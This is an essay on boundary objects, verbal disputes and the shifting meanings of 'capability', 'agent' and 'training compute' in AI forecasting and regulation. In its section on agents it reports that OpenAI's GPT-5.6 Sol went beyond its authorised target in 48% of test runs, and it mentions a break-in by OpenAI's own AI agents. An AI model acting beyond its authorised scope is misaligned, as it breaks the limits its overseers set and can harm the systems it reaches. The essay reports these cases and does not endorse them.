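The groups' working needs come from a task they must do together. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online essay on the paper, explains that a boundary object arises when members of different communities must collaborate despite their different interests.

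Star first noticed the movement between loose and precise use in the history of brain surgery. In *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*, a posthumous German collection that includes the 2010 paper, Star (2017) describes how the nineteenth-century British physiologist David Ferrier applied electric current to the surface of monkeys' brains and tried to map the function of each area to the millimetre. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from the monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris underground.

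Ferrier's paper was a great success. Doctors and laboratory scientists could point to areas on its drawing and exchange data about them. Surgeons adapted the drawing when they needed a map for an operation, and physiologists adapted it to study injuries. The original was too inaccurate for an operation, but it was enough for the two professions to talk to each other. Groups can therefore coordinate well around a shared object that is inaccurate.

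### Who fixes the object, and what they leave out

Star thought that this freedom to move between versions tends not to last. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, she writes that administrators and regulators try to "standardize and make equivalent" the loose and precise versions. An official version is easier to check and enforce, but it leaves out some of what people know.

Star studied doctors in nineteenth-century England who asked the families of epileptic patients to record seizures on printed checklists. The families, nearly all of them poor, wrote in the margins whatever the form had no space for. They noted that one patient had eaten too much hot soup the day before, and that others had been out in the night air or travelled alone in a carriage. Star saw a whole folk medicine in these notes, but the doctors treated them as unimportant and filed them away. Perhaps none of these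 things caused a seizure, but nobody could find out because nobody collected the remarks in a form that allowed comparison.

In a box of old receipts and reports at the Berkeley museum, Star found a dried-out bluebird with a letter from a man who had picked it up in his front yard and wanted Grinnell to identify it. The bird had no proper label and so no value to a professional biologist, but Grinnell, who was also a keen bird-watcher, kept it with the paperwork. Star became interested in everything, including people, that ends up in leftover categories such as "not otherwise specified".

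Forms were still worth using, because without the checklists the doctors would have had no comparable records. But besides who fixed the meaning of a shared word, it also matters what that person left out and whether anyone kept it.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate researchers and governments have shared climate sensitivity as a boundary object in forecasts that look decades ahead. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley traced its history in *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998). Lahn's *Boundary Objects* draws on their work in a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

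Climate sensitivity began as a way to compare computer models. Modellers doubled the carbon dioxide in each model and noted how much warmer it became, and early assessment reports summarised the results as a range of 1.5–4.5°C. Policymakers wanted to know how much warming to expect, and they took the range as the answer. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, made the range one of his main messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate convention, held in Berlin in 1995. By then, people at the conference understood climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the real climate. Their interest led scientists to spend more effort on estimating that property.

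The range had stayed the same while its meaning changed. A spread of model results shows how much the models disagree, and the true figure might lie outside it if they all share an error. A range for the climate itself is a claim about where the true figure lies. AI forecasts are open to the same confusion, because a spread of expert opinions measures how much the experts disagree, and readers can easily mistake it for the range of likely outcomes.

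Van der Sluijs and colleagues think concepts of this kind last because their imprecision lets different groups care about different aspects of one concept and still work together. That may explain why governments and modellers kept using the same range, even though the warming at the top is three times the warming at the bottom.

In 2008 the climate scientists Knutti and Hegerl put the likely range of climate sensitivity at about 2–4.5°C and wrote of "disturbingly little progress" in narrowing it over decades. They noted that the lower limit, which scientists knew fairly well, was already useful to policymakers. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, still described the question as having no clear answer. The IPCC's sixth assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in 2021. This supports the idea that climate sensitivity was a working boundary object, because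 scientists had kept refining their own version and the shared version could change to include what they learned.

Lahn describes other climate concepts that fared differently. To compare greenhouse gases, the IPCC's first assessment converted each one into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over a chosen period. Gases stay in the atmosphere for different lengths of time, so the choice of period greatly affects the result. The scientists offered three periods for discussion. Governments soon treated the conversion as a settled fact, because a carbon market needs an exact price. This is the kind of fixing Star described, and the choice about how much weight to give near-term warming disappeared in the process.

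The 2°C limit on warming also meant different things to different groups. The European Union adopted it in 1996, trusting that it rested on science. Scientists usually call it a political target, and some have criticised its scientific basis. If each side believed the other had justified the target, it was close to what Lasser-Chere and colleagues call a counterfeit boundary object.

The "Bali Box" was a table the IPCC published in 2007 of the emission cuts that developed countries would need to make to stay within 2°C of warming. Negotiators with different interests at first accepted it as a basis for discussion. Then the scientists who had produced the numbers worked out the cuts that developing countries would need to make. Critics called this unfair, and the table lost its authority. Lahn attributes this to the dispute exposing how closely the science and the politics depended on each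 other. It may also have mattered that the first table left the developing countries' share open, so each negotiator could imagine an acceptable answer.

### Coordination through traces of work

Star and Griesemer attribute the museum's success to social means such as bargains, rewards and rules. Sims (2023), in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy*, argues that boundary objects and trading zones also need a cognitive explanation. In Sims's modest sense of the word, a system is cognitive if its parts work together so that it reaches a goal from many starting points, as a dog reaches a thrown stick from anywhere in a field. None of the parts needs to have the goal in mind.

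Termites build their mounds by dropping pellets of sand that carry a scent, which prompts other termites to drop theirs nearby. Biologists use the word "stigmergy" for this kind of coordination, in which the traces of earlier work guide what comes next. People also coordinate this way, as when builders start on the walls because they see that the concrete floor is dry, whether or not a manager tells them to.

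Sims argues that a boundary object carries several such traces at once and that each group has learned to read its own. A taxidermist can see from a half-prepared specimen what remains to be done, and a curator can see whether it is ready for the collection. Sims also thinks the equivalent circuits at MIT were boundary objects rather than part of a pidgin, as Galison believed. Engineers read them as electrical circuits and physicists read them as descriptions of waves, but both could work with the same drawing.

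Sims's account adds to the social one by explaining why people need training before they can use a shared object, and why a form has to contain something each group can act on. Sims calls it a sketch and wants more fieldwork to test it. It applies equally well to astrologers, who coordinate their calculations around shared charts. Sims accepts this and replies that the theory was never meant to separate science from pseudoscience. That is reasonable, but it means that successful coordination around a forecast gives us no reason to believe the forecast.

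### When the label explains something

Sims illustrates boundary objects with a supermarket checkout, where the shopper sees the items on the belt as that evening's supper and the cashier sees barcodes to scan. But almost everything means different things to different people. If groceries on a belt count as a boundary object, it is hard to think of anything that doesn't, and we might learn nothing new from the label.

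Star had a similar worry, and wrote that the concept isn't useful at every scale or to people who use only part of the theory. Geoffrey Bowker, her partner and co-author, writes in his preface to the German collection that for her the real question was when something is a boundary object. The same thing could be one during a piece of work but not afterwards.

Star did not turn this into a test. The three questions below are a new one, based on her three components.

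1. What work are the groups doing together that requires the object?
2. Does each group have its own precise version, and do people move between that version and the shared one?
3. Does the difference in meaning help, or would the groups cooperate just as well if they all understood the object in the same way?

The museum's specimens pass the test. Grinnell needed other people's animals, he had his own detailed use for them, and few trappers would have helped if they'd had to adopt his theory first. The groceries fail the third question because the queue would move just as fast if the shopper and the cashier thought about food the same way.

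Fossils in one of Star and Griesemer's examples had plenty of interpretive flexibility but did not serve as boundary objects. An expedition of the period in Mongolia found local people who considered fossils sacred and sometimes dissolved them in liquid and drank them. Palaeontologists valued the same fossils for research. The local people were guarding the fossils against the scientists, so there was no joint work for the fossils to support.

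Wang's example of AI safety also has trouble with the first question, because the White House's Blueprint and California's SB 1047 did not come from a common task that depended on the word "safe". "Safety" may be a boundary object in other settings, such as an institute where engineers and lawyers must write a test procedure together.

Asking people whether they use a shared object is not enough to find out whether they do. In the early 1990s Star helped develop a computer system for biologists who studied a small worm to exchange data. When she telephoned their laboratories, they said they liked the system and were using it. But when she visited, several could not find it or thought a colleague who was away that day had it, and they said they were just about to use it. Star did not think they were lying. They liked the system but did not know how to make it a reliable part of their work,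 which she learned only by visiting. Similarly, a government that cites an AI forecast in its strategy may not have used it to decide anything.

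## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Grinnell and his trappers worked together for years without agreeing on what a specimen was for, because their work didn't depend on the answer. But when one forecaster says AI will be highly capable by 2030 and another denies it, a person planning for 2030 needs to know whether they expect different events or only use "capable" differently. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a way to find out.

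### When two people only seem to disagree

The American philosopher William James described an argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole way. Everyone agreed about how the man and the squirrel had moved, so they had nothing left to argue about once James separated the two meanings.

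Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. This covers cases where someone tries to use a word as everyone else does and gets it wrong. Those cases would be left out if a verbal dispute were defined more simply, as one where each party uses the sentence to make a different claim. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German speaking English, replies that there are far fewer, because he takes "billion" to mean what "Billion" means in German, a million million, which is a thousand times the English figure. Guido means to speak ordinary English, so his sentence contradicts Fozzy's and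 is false, even though they don't disagree about the population.

The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. If two people agree that the man went round some animal but only one of them thinks it was a mouse, they disagree about the facts. Many disputes are partly verbal, because the parties disagree about the facts and also use words differently. According to Knoll, philosophers still argue about the exact nature of merely verbal disputes, but they widely accept that the parties must have no relevant disagreement about the subject and must use at least one key expression differently.

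People can also agree only in words, when they accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. The engineer, the economist and the security scholar may have done this with AI capability. Such agreement is harder to notice than a dispute, because nobody has a reason to ask what the others mean.

### Taking the word away

The obvious remedy is to ask everyone to define their terms, but people often can't define words that they use perfectly well. The method of elimination doesn't need definitions. It has three steps:

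1. The parties stop using the suspect word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. They look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, it was about words, except in some cases involving very basic concepts.

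Chalmers applies this test to whether O. J. Simpson, the former American football player, was a murderer. People barred from using the word "murderer" can still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so the dispute is factual. If two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet but agree about its size and orbit, they will struggle to find a disagreement they can state without the word "planet".

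The second step needs care because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others. As a rough test, a new sentence is part of the old dispute if reasonable people who came to agree on whether it is true would then agree about the old sentence too. Agreement on the new sentence also must not resolve the old dispute merely by fixing what the disputed word means. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Agreeing about tradition might end the dispute over Pluto, but only by settling how to use "planet".

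The subscript gambit is a special version for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They replace the word "freedom" with "freedom-1" for the first ability and "freedom-2" for the second. They may then find that they disagree about whether anyone can be morally responsible without freedom-2, which is a real dispute. Or they may agree that freedom-1 supports a weaker kind of responsibility and that freedom-2 would be worth more if anyone had it. In that case they were only arguing about which ability should be called "freedom".

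People sometimes protest that they still disagree about which concept is *really* freedom. Chalmers asks what could depend on the answer. A survey or a dictionary can settle how most speakers use the word. He would rather ask what role people want a concept to play and then look for whatever can play it. He expects most contested words to have several useful concepts near them, and thinks several different things deserve to be called genes.

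The method also helps when a dispute isn't about words, or when there is no dispute. A forecaster working alone who restates a prediction without its most impressive word will have a clearer prediction.

### Disputes that survive every rewording

Suppose two moral philosophers agree about everything that will happen if someone breaks a promise, but one thinks breaking it would be right and the other thinks it would be wrong. Without the word "right", they can still argue about what the person ought to do. Without any moral words, they can't state their disagreement at all, so under the third step the dispute would count as verbal.

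Chalmers thinks this conclusion is wrong and that they have just run out of vocabulary. He calls such disputes bedrock. Another example is whether mice are conscious, since two people could agree about everything a mouse does and still disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be one. His other candidates for bedrock include existence, some concepts of space and time, and some laws of nature. "Car" is not a candidate, because if two people agree on everything else about a vehicle, whether it counts as a car makes no difference to the facts.

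The exception can be abused, since anyone who can't restate a claim could call it bedrock. Chalmers believes this defence rarely applies, but has no foolproof way to tell when it does. Philosophers disagree even about whether consciousness is bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can notice, report and do, no further question about its consciousness remains.

Cohnitz thinks the exception lets philosophers off too easily, because they usually argue about fundamental notions and so could almost always claim it. Suppose two apples lie on a table. Humans see two objects, while Martians see three because they count the pair as an object too. They could agree that there are two objects in the human sense and three in the Martian sense. But if their basic concepts of existence differ, the humans may keep insisting that the third object isn't really there. Cohnitz argues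 that the two sides would still be talking past each other, but would have no words that could show them this. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, and admits that these methods can't establish whether a particular dispute is one.

"Capability" seems much closer to "car" than to "existence". The exception matters more when people argue about whether an AI system has intentions or what a government ought to do with a forecast.

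### Objections to the method

The new vocabulary may be as ambiguous as the old. Someone who replaces "murderer" with "killer" has gained little if people also disagree about what killing is. They can repeat the procedure on the new word until they reach terms they share, or bedrock terms that can't be explained in more basic ones. This may take a long time. Some philosophers would say that it never has a proper end, because words form a web in which none is more basic than the rest, and Chalmers has no conclusive argument against them. In practice, though, two people only need enough common ground for the question they are discussing.

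Another objection, from Cohnitz, is that the definition requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean, but young children use words well before they can think about meaning. A looser definition avoids this problem by counting a dispute as verbal if reasonable parties who came to agree on the meaning of the key word would then agree about the sentence. Cohnitz considers this version closer to the truth.

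Deferring to experts about a word's meaning raises a separate problem, because a speaker's sentence can then mean something other than what the speaker has in mind. Guido meant "billion" in whatever sense English speakers give it, so their usage made his sentence false regardless of the number he was thinking of. A minister who says that a model is "capable" of office work, meaning whatever the engineers mean, has made a claim about test results even if she was picturing fewer clerks. Her colleagues can use the engineers' definition to check whether her sentence is true, but not to find out what she expects to happen. They would have to ask her to say what she expects without the word "capable".

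The most serious objection is that some words are worth arguing about. Chalmers accepts this for contracts and promises, and for law, where people may have to settle what counts as murder or marriage before they can decide a case. Words such as "torture" also carry a judgement that affects how people treat an act. He thinks astronomers could reasonably argue about whether Pluto is a planet, because they were arguing about what "planet" ought to mean, given its uses in science and in wider culture.

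Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, argues that elimination isn't enough. Suppose one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another for political violence intended to spread fear through a wider community. They argue about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. Once they stop using the word, they find they agree. But everyone else continues to debate terrorism, and the next two people will run into the same confusion. Vermeulen calls such disputes "vital" because they affect what a larger debate is about.

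Her remedy is explication, a method she adapts from Carnap, in which people deliberately revise a word's meaning to suit their purpose. Economists did this with "poverty" when they separated absolute from relative poverty and tried to make the concept measurable. For "terrorism", the purpose might be to find out whether some political violence is morally different from the rest. People also need a short label for the meaning they choose, because a subject without a name is hard to raise. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, the state removes words for freedom and resistance so that people cannot easily discuss them.

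Vermeulen also finds a fault in the rough test for whether one dispute is part of another. Suppose Hanna says John has no car. Muriel, who confuses "car" with "cat", says he has one, and she also believes he has just bought a BMW. They may agree that he no longer owns his Toyota and still reasonably disagree about whether he has a car. Settling one factual question therefore doesn't always end the dispute it belongs to.

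The two philosophers hold similar views, as Vermeulen acknowledges. Chalmers thinks that what a word ought to mean is a real question, and he speaks well of Carnap's method. To revise a word sensibly, people first have to know which meanings are in use and what depends on each, and elimination can reveal this. Explication then requires them to agree on the word's purpose. If lawyers and moral philosophers want the word for different purposes, Vermeulen would have them split it into two.

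### Capability in three professions

Evaluators use "capability" to mean success in tests, while security scholars use it to mean a group's power to do harm. For economists, higher output depends on which tasks a firm can profitably have the system do. Chalmers discusses none of these uses.

The evaluator's and the economist's senses can give different answers even for a single task. Suppose a model processes an invoice for $1 and gets 90 out of 100 right, while a clerk charges $5 per invoice and makes no mistakes. The firm can't tell which ten are wrong without checking them all, at $4.50 each. Using the model then costs at least $5.50 per invoice, so the evaluator reports 90% success and the economist concludes that the model can't do the job at a profit. If somebody invents a way to check an invoice for $2, the economist's answer may change even though the model hasn't.

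In security studies, threat depends on intent as well as capability. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the threat that one state perceives from another as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so a powerful neighbour thought to have no hostile intent is not perceived as a threat. Capability here includes money, people and materials as well as knowledge. An AI model adds to a group's capability only if it supplies something the group lacked.

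If the three can't use the word "capability", they have to make separate forecasts about test scores, profitable tasks and the damage that groups can do. Each can accept the other two forecasts, and anyone who thought all three were forecasting the same thing will see that they weren't.

They may still disagree about how the three are connected. The evaluator may expect firms to use a system profitably within a year of its passing a test, while the economist expects them to take ten years to reorganise their work. They may also disagree about whether a system that does well on hacking tasks would help an untrained criminal, who would also have to choose a target and avoid arrest. These are disagreements about facts, and people can attach dates and probabilities to them. It would be better to split the word "capability", as Vermeulen suggests for "terrorism", than to give it one meaning for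 everybody, because each profession has a good use for its own.

### One model with two scores

Evaluators also disagree among themselves about capability. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of small, turn-based games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

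When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, reported both that score and one of 62.7%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it remembers between moves. The Standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations into summaries (compaction).

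ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, and gave the cost of each run, shown here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
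| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

If nobody could say "the model's capability", very little would remain of the dispute over whether that capability is 99.9% or 62.7% on these games. Nobody contests the scores or the costs, and both sides describe the harnesses in the same way. OpenAI had already conceded in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that evaluations usually measure a model together with its settings, software and prompts. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a TNW news article, makes a similar point against the company, that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model.

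ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as ways of answering different questions and will publish both results with labels, an example of the subscript gambit. The labels don't show that the two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort.

Several disagreements remain, including which score better predicts what Astra will do elsewhere. OpenAI favours the settings it uses in its own products, and explains that the official July harness held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by throwing away its reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems odd to test a model without this ability. ARC Prize replies that the model can write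 down whatever it needs to keep, and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. A shared interface also makes it fair to compare models from different companies.

ARC Prize had a further reason to distrust harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet allows general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it. The Decoder also reports an earlier test with Duke University that shows why this matters. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness written by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features, so Astra's higher score seems to comply with Chollet's rule, but the features may not help equally with other work.

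People also disagree about how much of the result to credit to the model. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, which seems to credit the harness with most of the result. But similar memory features can't account for the score alone. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Astra reached nearly 100%, although the comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from games that are not public. If a good memory helps a strong model more than a weak one, there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

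Some critics suspect that companies choose test conditions that make their models look better. According to TNW, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. The dispute can be restated without that word by asking which conditions OpenAI could choose from and what it gained by choosing. The six adapter scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, so picking the best gained little, and the choice of harness mattered far more.

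Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both reports may be right, because a programmer can pay OpenAI to use the features with OpenAI's models, but a rival company can't simply apply them to its own models.

The critic Gary Marcus and OpenAI disagree about facts, so agreeing on terms would not settle their dispute. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but considers the robustness of the ability the key question, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. People could test Marcus's prediction by giving Astra open-ended tasks and counting its failures.

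The dispute over what "score" ought to mean on a public leaderboard is a vital verbal dispute in Vermeulen's sense, because the confusion spread well beyond the people who ran the tests. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published this comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

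The economist can't answer the question with any of these scores. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical human tester, but a firm pays for a finished task, however few actions it took. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents. An economist would use the $12.78, because an employer has to pay wages. Other evidence about Astra's economic value is mixed. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra did better than its predecessor at long pieces of office work and worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, while costing 75% more per task. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on paid work.

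### Four kinds of agent

Forecasts often mention "AI agents", but "agent" was a technical term in several fields before anyone applied it to chatbots:

| Field | What counts as an agent | What people want to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Economics** | Someone who acts on another's behalf and has interests of their own | How to pay and monitor them so that they do what the employer wants |
| **Reinforcement learning**, the training of AI by reward | Anything that chooses actions and receives rewards | Which way of choosing earns the most reward |
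| **Security studies** | A state, group or person who may do harm on purpose | What they are able to do and what they want |
| **Philosophy**, on a common account | A being that acts intentionally, for reasons | What it intended and whether it is responsible |

A chess program can be an agent in reinforcement learning but in none of the other fields. An estate agent fits the economist's definition but usually not the security scholar's.

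A test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by its own AI agents in July 2026, shows how the senses of "agent" get mixed up. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it was allowed to do. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A reinforcement learning researcher would readily say that Sol was acting as an agent. An economist might agree, because somebody had delegated a task and got something else. A security scholar would want to know whether Sol meant harm, and a philosopher would want to know whether it had any intentions at all.

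Without the word "agent", all four can accept the 48% and turn to disagreements that matter more. The economist's theory attributes misbehaviour to the agent's own interests and recommends better incentives, but Sol receives no wages, so it's doubtful that the remedy applies. The security scholar may attribute the attack to the company that ran the model. They may also disagree about whether Astra would stay within its limits outside this test, which OpenAI designed and reported itself. Live Science reports that safety concerns later led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

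Recent work tends to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with several questions of degree. ARC Prize divides what it calls agentic intelligence into exploring, building a model of the surroundings, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Two people who disagree about whether a self-driving car is an agent might easily agree that it has high autonomy and low generality.

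The new words need the same scrutiny as the old one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as a system's capacity to act without outside direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines it by the user's role, which ranges from operating the system to merely observing it, and treats it as a design choice separate from capability. A system that could work alone but is designed to ask permission at every step might therefore have high autonomy under the first definition and low autonomy under the second. Forecasters who expect "more autonomy" should say whether they mean that systems will be able to do more unsupervised or that people will let them.

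Security scholars could similarly adapt Singer's formula by replacing intent with a measured tendency, such as how often a system exceeds its instructions. They could then multiply capability by that tendency without deciding whether software wants anything. But the replacement loses part of the original idea. Governments try to change an enemy's intent with threats and promises, and deterrence depends on the enemy understanding them. Experiments would be needed to find out whether an AI system responds to threats in the same way.

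Some people would still want to know whether the system really intends anything. Chalmers notes that some philosophers might add intentional states to the list of bedrock concepts. If those philosophers are right, two people could agree about every grade and every measured tendency and still disagree about whether the system has intentions. A forecaster who predicts how often systems will exceed their instructions doesn't need to settle this, but a court might need to if the law made punishment depend on what the system intended.

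## Training compute in engineering, economics and law

GPT-6 Astra's two scores show how hard it would be to enforce a law that applied only to "highly capable" models. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have instead tied legal duties to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Engineers use it to plan and compare training runs. Economists convert it into a monetary cost or treat it as an input to production, and regulators use it to decide which companies must report to them.

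### How engineers count operations

A language model contains billions of parameters, or weights. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The computer then works backward to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward step. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

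**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Austria's regulator estimated a similar amount for Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin.

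The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Other models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few groups at a time. Epoch AI counts only the active groups. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴, although its size and the amount of training text would be the same.

Engineers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At half the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. On the same assumptions, a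 run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working for about 105 days.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One language model in the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters, and its training took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters, but its training took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it used eleven times as much text.

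### What economists make of the same number

An economist would first ask what the operations cost. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per H100, the 25 million chip-hours cost about $50 million. If the rent halves, so does the cost, but the engineer's count stays the same.

Compute is also an input to production, alongside researchers' labour and data. Economists study how far a company can replace one input with another, for example by hiring more researchers or buying better data and using fewer chips. They use growth models to study the same question for the whole economy. On this view, training compute measures how much of one input the company used and may be a poor guide to the quality of the result.

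To better approximate a model's performance, forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the number of operations needed to reach a given performance has fallen since a reference year. If efficiency has tripled since last year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has the same effective compute as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year.

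If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ about 2.1 years later. The same tenfold reduction would take about 3.3 years if efficiency only doubled each year.

Measuring effective compute is less direct than counting operations. Researchers have to choose a test of performance and find out how many operations the old and new methods need to reach the same score. The result depends on the test, because a method that triples efficiency at predicting text may do much less for writing software. People who use effective compute therefore face the arguments about capability that a plain count of operations avoids.

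### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Companies allocate computing resources well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

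A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model isn't among the most advanced. It can't do so by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the same category after assessing its capabilities or impact.

Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the 10²⁵ figure but seems not to have done so by early October 2026.

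The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider has lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the models below 10²³ in its sample came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. It was deciding which organisations to regulate, although the guidelines express the decision as a number of operations.

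The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two states have since adopted the same number:

| Law | Compute line | Second test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10²⁵ | None | In force, with fines possible since August |
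| **US executive order** | 10²⁶ | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **California's SB 53** | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act, first version** | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act, amended** | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

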